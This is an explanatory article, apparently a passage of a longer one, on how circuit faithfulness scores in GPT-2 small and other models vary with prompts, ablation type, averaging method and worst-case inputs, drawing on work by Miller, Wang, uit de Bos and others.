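# How stable circuit faithfulness scores are across prompts, random seeds and datasets

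## Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness score

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its answers. Much of the work on language models looks for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers think carries out a particular task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. To test this, they disable the rest of the network and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness score, and the missing share is the shortfall. A score of 87%, the usual figure for the best-known circuit in the language model GPT-2, means a shortfall of 13 percentage points.

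A faithfulness score is measured on particular prompts, with particular values replacing the disabled parts. Changing either may change the score, and repeating the search for the circuit may produce a different circuit. If the score varies by ten points between equally reasonable sets of prompts, a 13-point shortfall is weak evidence that the circuit is missing something. If the score barely changes, the shortfall more likely reflects a real omission.

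### A transformer as a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then carries a running total of vectors, called the residual stream. Attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) read their input from this stream and add their results back to it, as an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread explains. An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, while an MLP works on one position at a time. At the end, the model converts the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

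Because the stream is a sum, researchers can redraw the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final output. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so an edge carries each node's output to every later node. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which circuit researchers study more than any other model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. That makes 156 heads and MLPs, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. The number is so high partly because each head has three separate inputs (its query, key and value), each with its own incoming edges.

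*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a circuit as a subgraph made up of the input and output nodes and a subset of the edges that connect them. It calls everything else the complement. Proposing a circuit for a task means claiming that the model would behave in much the same way on that task if the complement carried no information about the prompt. The claim does not cover other tasks.

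### Three recurring tasks

Here, a task is a set of prompts on which the model shows some regular behaviour, and a measure of that behaviour. Researchers usually generate the prompts from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, objects or numbers. They also need corrupted prompts, which resemble the prompts under test (the clean prompts) but have the decisive information changed.

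*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI) as a circuits task. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The paper uses 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The opening clause can give the two names in either order. These orders are called ABBA (as in the example above) and BABA, where A is the correct answer and B is the repeated name. The corrupted prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and nothing singles out an answer.

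The greater-than task has just one template. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. They varied the century, the start year and the noun, which they drew from a pool of 120. In the corrupted prompt, the start year ends in 01, which makes almost every continuation valid.

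In the subject-verb agreement (SVA) task, the prompt stops just before the verb. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer plural verbs such as "are" or "have". The corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", requires a singular verb.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. In IOI, for example, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov replace only the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely as answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replace it with "Mary", which makes John the right answer instead of Mary. The disabled part of the model then makes John more likely, and the circuit has to outweigh that effect to produce the original answer, whereas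 with "Sally" the disabled part makes neither name more likely than the other.

### Running the circuit without the rest

Ablation means replacing activations, the values that nodes pass along, so that they no longer carry the information that matters about the clean prompt. The standard test of an edge-level circuit, in the form that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov describe, goes like this:

1. Run the full model on the clean prompt and record its output.
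2. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every node.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt again, but let only the circuit's edges carry current values. Every other edge carries the stored value from step 2.
4. Compare the final output with the output from step 1.

In step 3, a node $v$ therefore receives the input

$$\sum_{(u,v)} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

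where the sum runs over all earlier nodes $u$. Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its stored output from the corrupted run, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary clean run. With none, it reproduces the corrupted run. Note that $z_u$ need not equal the output of $u$ in step 1, because some of the inputs to $u$ may themselves be replacements. A missing edge early in the model can therefore disturb nodes much further on, even if those nodes belong to the circuit.

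In this version of the test, called resample ablation, the replacement values come from one corrupted prompt. Mean ablation instead uses activations averaged over a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name prompts separately for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Averaging removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name appears, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name belongs there. Zero ablation, a cruder option, sets the activations to zero. Wang and colleagues avoided it because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may depend on the average activation.

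Researchers can also ablate whole nodes. Ablating a node changes what every later node reads from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what a single later node reads (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). Edge ablation can thus remove a head's contribution to one part of the model and leave its contribution to another intact.

### Turning the comparison into a number

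The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The usual measure for greater-than is the probability difference, which is the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones and ranges from −1 to 1. Studies of subject-verb agreement use either measure, comparing verbs that agree with the subject to verbs that don't.

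Write $d_M$ for the full model's logit difference on a prompt and $d_C$ for the circuit's. Wang and colleagues average each over all prompts and then compare the averages. As a percentage, this is the logit difference recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{\operatorname{mean}(d_C)}{\operatorname{mean}(d_M)}$$

Miller and colleagues contrast this with a second calculation, which takes the percentage for each prompt and then averages the percentages. The two can give different results. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the first formula gives 100%. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

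More recent work tends to move the zero point. With $m$ for the average of whichever measure the task uses, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where "empty" means the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 now means that the circuit does no better than no circuit at all, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The change can matter a good deal. If the full model scores 0.8, the circuit 0.5 and the fully ablated model −0.4, the plain ratio is 62.5% while this formula gives 75%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use a ratio of the same form for each clean and corrupted pair, and report its distance from 1 under the name unfaithfulness.

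All of these ratios can exceed 100%, and researchers disagree about what that means. Mueller and colleagues note that some studies use faithfulness to measure how well a circuit performs the task, while others use it to measure how closely the circuit matches the full model's behavior. A score of 120% is fine for the first purpose, but for the second it is as much of an error as 80%. The second purpose matters when researchers use a shortfall to detect missing parts of the circuit.

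Two other measures look at the output more directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full model's probabilities $P$ with the circuit's probabilities $Q$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. Agreement on the top answer is a simpler measure, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model rank the same token first. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) instead reports the share on which they disagree, as the circuit error.

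Errors on different prompts can cancel out in the logit difference recovered, but not in KL divergence. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than the other name on each of two prompts, while the circuit gives it a logit 5 higher on one and 1 higher on the other. The circuit is off by 2 logits both times, but in opposite directions, so the average logit difference recovered is 100%. The KL divergence is above zero on both prompts, because a changed logit difference means that the relative probabilities of the two names have changed, so its average is above zero too. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer KL divergence partly for this reason. Shi and colleagues instead suggest taking the absolute or squared error on each prompt before averaging. In the example, the average absolute error is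 2 logits.

KL divergence also has drawbacks, because it registers changes anywhere in the vocabulary, including among words unrelated to the two names, and has no natural 100% mark. Agreement on the top answer is easy to interpret but coarse. In the example, the circuit may well rank "Mary" first on both prompts, in which case this measure shows no error.

### A varying score or a different circuit

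A circuit can be "unstable" in two ways. A fixed circuit's faithfulness score can vary from prompt to prompt, which Wu and colleagues call sample-wise variance. Repeating the search can also return a different set of edges, which they call resampling variance when the data is new and rephrasing variance when the wording is new.

Neither kind of instability implies the other. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. A search might return one circuit on one run and the other on the next. The two circuits would share no edges, but both would get a perfect score. Conversely, a search could return the same edges every time, and their score could still vary widely from prompt to prompt.

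The search for a circuit, called circuit discovery, is usually automated. ACDC, the method of Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time. It permanently deletes an edge if ablating it raises the KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold. This is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the difference between each edge's corrupted and clean activations by a gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes with the receiving node's input. A gradient at a single point can give a poor estimate, for instance where the response is flat, so Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

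Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem. Each edge has an average effect over all the task's prompts, but researchers can only estimate it from the prompts they have. They then apply a selection rule to the estimates to choose which edges to include in the circuit. An edge just above the cutoff in one dataset may fall just below it in another, even though its estimated effect has hardly changed. To study this problem, researchers resample one dataset many times (the bootstrap) and measure how much the edges of the resulting circuits overlap (the Jaccard index).

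### What can vary, and how to express it

Several things can differ between two runs of what looks like the same experiment:

- The prompts. Two samples from the same templates contain different names, objects or years.
- The templates. Another sentence frame can express the same task with a different word order or length.
- The corrupted prompts. The IOI data of Conmy and colleagues gives each clean prompt a partner that differs only in its names. By contrast, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combine every clean prompt in their sample with every corrupted one, so that the object and place may differ too.
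- The size of the dataset. This covers the prompts for discovery, the prompts for testing and, under mean ablation, the prompts that supply the average.
- The random seed of the experiment, the starting number for a computer's random choices. It can determine which prompts enter the sample and any random steps in discovery. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits from separate draws, where a draw is one independent repetition of sampling the data and discovering a circuit.
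- The training seed of the model. Training the same architecture again from other random starting weights produces another network, in which a given head need not do the same job. Experiments on a single published copy of GPT-2 small reveal nothing about this source.

The type of ablation, the score's formula and the discovery threshold can also change the result, but researchers can fix and report these choices. Méloux and colleagues therefore separate sensitivity to the sample from sensitivity to the method.

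Three terms describe the size of the variation. The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. For $n$ independent prompts, it is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the average.

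The standard deviation of a circuit's score across prompts is easy to confuse with the standard error of its average score. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the standard error is 4 points over 100 independent prompts and 0.4 points over 10,000. Adding prompts makes the average more precise, but scores on single prompts still vary just as much. The standard error also reflects only what varied in the sample, so ten thousand prompts from one template give a precise score for that template but no information about other templates.

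The coefficient of variation depends on whether researchers average the faithfulness score or its shortfall from 100%. If repeated tests give a mean score of 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the coefficient is about 0.02 for the score but 0.2 for the 10-point shortfall, although the standard deviation is the same in both cases.

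## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 measured under different conditions

The 87% score comes from one test of the circuit that performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test on the same circuit, changing one condition at a time. Some seemingly minor changes to the set-up moved the score by tens of points. Their study raised the question of how much such a score depends on the circuit and how much on the test.

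### The original test

Wang and colleagues built the circuit by hand from 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others pass that information to the end of the prompt, where the "name movers" copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit also specifies the position in the prompt at which each head acts, such as the second "John" or the last word. It contains 1.1% of all possible head-position pairs.

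Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all pairs outside the circuit. According to Miller and colleagues, the means were taken over about seven three-name prompts per template. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs, so the score applies only to the attention heads. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 (13%) lower, giving the circuit a score of 87%.

The missing 13% is not necessarily due to heads that the circuit lacks, because adding heads that the model uses can widen the shortfall. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without two classes of heads: negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name, and backup name movers, which take over when the ordinary name movers are disabled. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's, so zero is a perfect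 match. The simpler circuit scored 0.1 and the full one 0.46. They call these results comparable, but if anything the simpler circuit did better. They could tell that it was less complete only by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model, after which the model did much better than the circuit.

### Name order and the size of the averaging set

The original dataset mixes two name orders, ABBA, where the correct name comes first, and BABA, where it comes second. When Miller and colleagues scored the circuit on each group separately, its scores were consistently higher on BABA prompts, although the sentences are otherwise the same.

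Miller and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the circuit's mechanism suggests a possible reason. Wang and colleagues found that the name movers avoid "John" partly because earlier heads pass them the position where "John" first appeared, and that this position signal has a larger effect than the identity of the name. Swapping the two names changes that position. Whatever the cause, the overall score depends on the mix of BABA and ABBA prompts. For example, if BABA prompts had a hypothetical score of 95% and ABBA prompts 79%, an even mix would give 87% and a three-to-one mix in favor of BABA would give 91%. Using a larger dataset with the same mix would not reveal this dependence.

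Miller and colleagues also found that the score rises steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the replacement averages. In a post about the paper, they report that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%, which they considered surprisingly few. They suspect an oversight in the code. The published implementation of the task divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, so a request for 100 prompts would leave each of the 15 templates with six or seven. Wang and colleagues used a different codebase for their experiments, but Miller and colleagues think it probably contained the same code.

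An average over a few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them. If the prompts are independent, the typical size of these traces shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, to about 38% of its single-prompt size with seven prompts and 10% with a hundred. Miller and colleagues suggest that a better average raises the score because these traces push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a clean average only removes information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the names in the averaged prompts will usually differ from the two names in the test prompt, and making a third name more likely does not in itself change the logit difference between those two.

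The score rises with the size of the averaging set, so part of the 13-point shortfall comes from imprecise replacement values and would disappear with a larger set, without any change to the circuit. Testing more prompts would not remove this part, because all the test prompts from a template share the same replacement values and therefore the same error.

### Changing what the ablation removes

Miller and colleagues also varied the ablation itself. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same method, so these choices do vary in practice.

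The largest change came from ablating edges instead of nodes. In the original test, a head in the circuit stays fully active at its specified position, and any other circuit head can read its output. This leaves some connections active that are not in the circuit diagram, such as those from the heads that track previous tokens to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated these extra connections too, the average score rose to nearly 150%, which means that under that test the parts outside the circuit, on balance, push the model away from the right answer. The edge test with specified positions best matches what Wang and colleagues claim about the circuit, and it puts the score about 50 points above 100% rather than 13 points below.

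Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score, and the difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. This fits the result for the averaging set, because an average over one prompt is that prompt's activation, which is what resample ablation uses. Scores also fell when Miller and colleagues ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies.

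*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) allows a rough comparison of how much the type of ablation and the choice of prompts matter. It ranks heads in GPT-2 small to find the backup name movers, and scores how well the ranking separates them from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, the score ranged from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation. The reported variation over four random draws of prompts was only 0.007 to 0.018, so changing the ablation mattered roughly ten times as much as drawing new prompts. The paper's own method, which accounts for backup heads mattering mainly when other heads are disabled, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four types of ablation it tried. Results therefore need not be sensitive to the type of ablation, although this experiment measures how well a method finds particular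 heads, not how faithful a circuit is.

### Two ways to average a percentage

Even with the same prompts and ablation, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the percentages for individual prompts than when they took the ratio of the averages, as Wang and colleagues had done.

An example with three prompts shows how far apart the results can be:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Percentage recovered |
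|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.7 | 2.47 | 387% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.47 / 2.7, or 91%, while the average of the ratios is 387% and the median ratio is 80%. On the third prompt the circuit is off by 0.9 logits, only slightly more than the 0.8 on each of the others, but dividing by 0.1 makes the percentage very large.

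The two calculations differ in how much weight each prompt gets. Write $d_{M,i}$ and $d_{C,i}$ for the logit differences of the model and the circuit on prompt $i$, and $r_i = d_{C,i}/d_{M,i}$ for the share recovered. Then

$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}(d_C)}{\operatorname{mean}(d_M)} = \frac{\sum_i d_{M,i}\, r_i}{\sum_i d_{M,i}}$$

so the ratio of averages is itself an average of the individual ratios, weighted by the strength of the full model's preference. In the example, the first two prompts have about 49% of the weight each and the third has about 1%. The average of the ratios gives each prompt a third.

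The gap between the two also has an exact form:

$$\operatorname{mean}(r) - \frac{\operatorname{mean}(d_C)}{\operatorname{mean}(d_M)} = -\frac{\operatorname{cov}(r, d_M)}{\operatorname{mean}(d_M)}$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(r, d_M)$, is negative if the share recovered tends to be higher where the model's preference is weaker. Miller and colleagues got higher scores by averaging the percentages, so the covariance in their data must be negative. A few extreme prompts could be enough to make it negative.

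A reviewer of the original IOI paper had raised this issue. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues replied that the order makes no difference because averaging is linear. That is true of differences but not of ratios. To show this, Miller and colleagues imagine a model whose logit difference is either 1 or −1 and averages one billionth, and a circuit whose logit difference is always 1. The ratio of the averages is then a billion, while the average of the ratios lies between −1 and 1.

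In this case the original formula fails, so neither order is safe in general. The ratio of averages fails when the model has almost no preference on average, which is not a concern for IOI, where the average logit difference is 3.56. The average of ratios fails when the model has almost no preference on even a few prompts. Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, but the 387% it gives in the table does not describe any of the three prompts. The ratio of averages at least has a clear meaning, since it is the share of the total logit difference that survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still defines faithfulness this way, after subtracting the score of the fully ablated model from both averages.

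### The spread over single prompts

Percentages for single prompts may make a poor average, but they show whether the circuit matches the model consistently, and the IOI circuit does not. Miller and colleagues report an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) of up to 50 percentage points across prompts. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and most were not close to 100%.

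Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's faithfulness scores should have a low variance as well as a good average. If the variance is high, they say, the choice of components has at least partly served to balance very high scores against very low ones. For example, if the full model's logit difference is the same on every prompt, one circuit might recover 87% of it every time, while another recovers 40% on half of the prompts and 134% on the rest. Both average 87%, but the first is always 13 points from 100% and the second is 47 points away on average. The first could be missing something that contributes steadily to the right answer. The second must be getting something wrong that helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so no single addition with a steady effect would repair it.

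Wang and colleagues chose the heads in the IOI circuit by patching connections on many random prompts and measuring the change in the average logit difference. This average can hide errors that cancel out, so Miller and colleagues urge researchers to test the worst case as well as the average.

Researchers disagree about how much of the spread should count against the circuit. Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores on single prompts are largely harmless, since they tend to occur where the full model gives the two candidate names nearly equal probability. This argument applies less to the interquartile range, which excludes the extremes.

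Variengien, who co-wrote the original circuit paper, found an even lower score and a similarly wide spread with a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test treats every route from the input to the output separately. Routes in the circuit receive the real prompt, and all others receive a prompt from the same template with different names. With the MLPs unrestricted, as in the original paper, the circuit recovered 50% of the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points over 100 prompts. A narrower version, which kept only the direct interactions between heads in the circuit, recovered 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

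The standard errors of these two averages are only about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the drop from 87%. Variengien attributes the drop to resample ablation, which does more damage here than mean ablation, and to selecting routes, which is stricter than selecting nodes. Yet the edge test of Miller and colleagues is also stricter than the node test, and it raised the score, so a stricter test can evidently move the result either way. Variengien still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of routes for describing how GPT-2 small performs the task, but concluded that many more routes matter. Variengien suspected that the spread arises because different names trigger different structures inside the model.

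### Docstrings and athletes

Miller and colleagues ran similar tests on two other circuits. The docstring circuit belongs to a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt contains the first line of a Python function, which names the function's inputs, and the start of a description that lists some of these names in order. The model has to supply the next name. The circuit's discoverers measured how often the correct name ranked first. With resample ablation of nodes, the circuit ranked it first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model.

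When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave a much higher score than resample ablation. They think the researchers who discovered the circuit would have trusted it significantly less if they had tested edges with resample ablation, and perhaps more if they had used mean ablation. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered the score sharply, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions. In the IOI tests, by contrast, ignoring token positions lowered the score.

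The probability the circuit assigned to the correct name also varied widely between prompts. The docstring prompts all have nearly the same format and differ mainly in the names they contain, so different sentence frames can hardly explain the variation.

Circuit scores in newer models are also sensitive to the type of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) normally tests docstring circuits with resample ablation and uses mean ablation as a check. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of its circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B was 0.00, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. In the older docstring circuit, mean ablation of edges gave a better score than resample ablation. Which ablation is harsher evidently depends on the model and the circuit.

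The third circuit comes from a Google DeepMind study of how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, chosen because the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Miller and colleagues counted how often the correct sport outranked the other two. The circuit scored 0% under resample ablation.

The replacement values explain this result. In each corrupted prompt, the athlete plays a different sport, so resample ablation gives the model evidence for a wrong answer. Mean ablation of the whole model removes the evidence and leaves accuracy at chance, about 33%. A score of 0% shows that the circuit cannot outweigh the evidence for the wrong sport, but the circuit may still contain information about the right one. Miller and colleagues add that the result does not refute the original study, which aimed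 to find where the model recalls facts, not to find a complete circuit. When they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed under both types of ablation, as expected if the model recalls the facts there.

### An edge that belongs under one ablation and not another

The choice of ablation can also determine which edges count as part of a circuit. Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model in advance, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such model reads a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the letters y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

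One edge in this model runs from the input to the only attention head that affects the output. The head uses only the information about each letter's position from this edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy. The output does not change, and the edge does not need to be part of the circuit. Zero ablation on the same model and prompts erases the position information, so the edge has to be included.

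Conmy and colleagues had tested three methods of circuit discovery, including ACDC, on this model and another that reverses a sequence. They took the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct answer, although the three methods use or approximate resample ablation. None fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues instead took the edges needed under resample ablation as the correct answer, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues had also changed two of the methods to score edges directly instead of nodes, so the comparison is cleanest for ACDC, which already worked on edges.

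Miller and colleagues conclude that to define a correct circuit, researchers must specify how they will ablate the rest of the model and measure the result, as well as which prompts they will use. They also suggest that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit for IOI with other methods. That is plausible, but the Tracr example proves only that it can happen in principle. In GPT-2, Miller and colleagues rescored an existing circuit and did not repeat the search.

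Some of the choices have a right answer. A circuit made of edges should be tested with edge ablation, and one that specifies token positions should be tested at those positions. The choice between mean and zero ablation depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to pick the right name. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that mean ablation has no fixed meaning until researchers specify which texts they average over. An average over ordinary web text would remove the information that a name comes next, just as zero ablation does. Miller and colleagues accepted the point. The averages behind the 87% come from sentences with names in the relevant positions, so that score measures how well the circuit chooses between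 names, but not how GPT-2 determines that a name should come next.

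## Three published circuits on their worst inputs

Miller and colleagues urged researchers to test circuits on their worst cases. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did so for the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and the docstring circuit in the four-layer transformer. Their method, adversarial circuit evaluation, looks for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. If a circuit lacks a component that matters on only a few prompts, its average score barely drops, but a safety measure built on the circuit could fail on those prompts.

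### Every clean prompt with every corrupted prompt

For each circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts and combined each clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gives a million pairs. For each pair they computed the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the full model's output on the clean prompt $x$, and $C(x,\tilde{x})$ is the circuit's output on $x$ under resample ablation with the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$. Unlike a percentage recovered, this measure does not divide by the full model's logit difference, so a weak preference in the model cannot inflate it.

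Earlier tests of these circuits used more closely matched pairs. Within a pair, the two IOI prompts shared an object and place, the two greater-than prompts shared a noun and century, and the two docstring prompts differed only in some of the parameter names (the names of the function's inputs). As a check, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also tested a million pairs matched this way.

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | Standard deviation | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
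|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IOI | crossed | 5.15 | 1.70 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.57 |
| IOI | matched | 0.59 | 0.53 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.47 |
| Docstring | crossed | 3.91 | 1.45 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 0.93 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.19 |
| Greater-than | crossed | 2.09 | 1.04 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.09 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.47 |

These values are easier to interpret as probabilities. If the full model is nearly certain of one token, the divergence is roughly $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the circuit assigns to that token. A divergence of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55%, 5.15 to 0.6%, and 14.64 to less than one in two million. A circuit that spread its probability evenly over all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

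Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso stress that the worst cases are far from the mean. In the crossed test, however, the IOI circuit's mean is itself poor, at 5.15. The circuit already fails on the typical pair, so the worst pairs are more severe failures rather than exceptions.

The tail of that distribution is also fairly close to a normal distribution's. The maximum for IOI is 5.57 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 4.9. The 99th percentile is closer still, at 2.41 standard deviations compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. The docstring circuit has a somewhat heavier tail (2.85) and the greater-than circuit a lighter one (2.05).

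### "Tiffany" and "them"

In the worst IOI pair, the clean prompt is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The corrupted prompt is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The three highest-ranked tokens are:

| Rank | Full model (logit) | Circuit (logit) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tiffany (19.60) | them (17.16) |
| 2 | the (14.24) | the (16.74) |
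| 3 | Sean (13.91) | Daniel (15.45) |

"Them" is a sensible way to continue the corrupted prompt, in which Daniel gives a drink to Samuel and Adam. As with the circuit for athletes' sports, resample ablation seems to have pushed the output towards an answer that suits the corrupted prompt. "Them" ranks first in eight of the ten worst pairs.

The usual IOI measure could miss this failure because it compares only the logits of the two names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso combined the Tiffany prompt with a different corrupted prompt, the divergence was 14.03 and "them" again came first. "Tiffany" came third and "Sean" was not in the top three, so the circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one, even though its top prediction was not a name.

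The reported divergences are also hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In one pair, the full model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first, yet the reported divergence is 13.50. The circuit's top three logits are 17.10, 15.63 and 15.48. Even if the circuit gave half its probability to tokens outside the top three, "Allison" would still have about 35%, and the divergence would be about 1. One docstring pair has the same problem. Its reported divergence is 12.07, although both outputs rank "port" first.

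Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reran the worst pairs to get the listed outputs, so the two runs may have differed. Whatever the cause, the sizes of the crossed divergences, including the mean of 5.15, need checking before anyone relies on them. The lists for matched pairs contain no such conflict.

### What remains when the prompts match

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend crossing by arguing that the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe does not use the object or the place. If that description is complete, changing them in the corrupted prompt should not raise the divergence. But the mean IOI divergence is almost nine times as high for crossed pairs as for matched ones. The template may also contribute, because the worst crossed prompts all use one template ("went to the house") and the worst matched prompts all use another ("had a lot of fun at the house").

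The worst matched cases look more extreme than the crossed ones when measured in standard deviations, at 15.47 for IOI and 9.19 for docstring. (The paper's text gives 9.97 for docstring, which is the divergence itself.) The worst divergences are smaller than in the crossed cases, but the standard deviations have shrunk even more.

The standard deviation is also a poor yardstick for values that cluster near zero and cannot go below it. An exponential distribution, in which larger values become steadily rarer, fits the matched IOI results much better than a normal one:

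| Point in the distribution | Exponential | Matched IOI pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| 99th percentile | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| 99.9th percentile | 5.91 | 6.12 |
| Largest of a million | 13.4 on average | 15.47 |

*Standard deviations above the mean.*

In a sample of a million exponential values, the maximum would exceed 15.47 about 7% of the time. The worst IOI pair is therefore not much worse than expected from the other pairs. The circuit makes errors of every size, with no clear gap between ordinary errors and breakdowns.

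One matched pair in a hundred still has a divergence above 2.49. If the full model is nearly certain of the right name, a divergence that large means the circuit gives that name a probability of about 8% or less. In the worst listed example, Jacob gives a necklace after spending time with Stephen. The full model ranks "Stephen" first, but the circuit ranks "Jacob" first, with a logit of 20.96 against 14.43 for the next token. The circuit repeats the giver's name in all ten listed pairs. This circuit is supposed to avoid the repeated name, so these pairs are better evidence of a missing part than the pairs that produced "them".

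### Kisses, necklaces and basketballs

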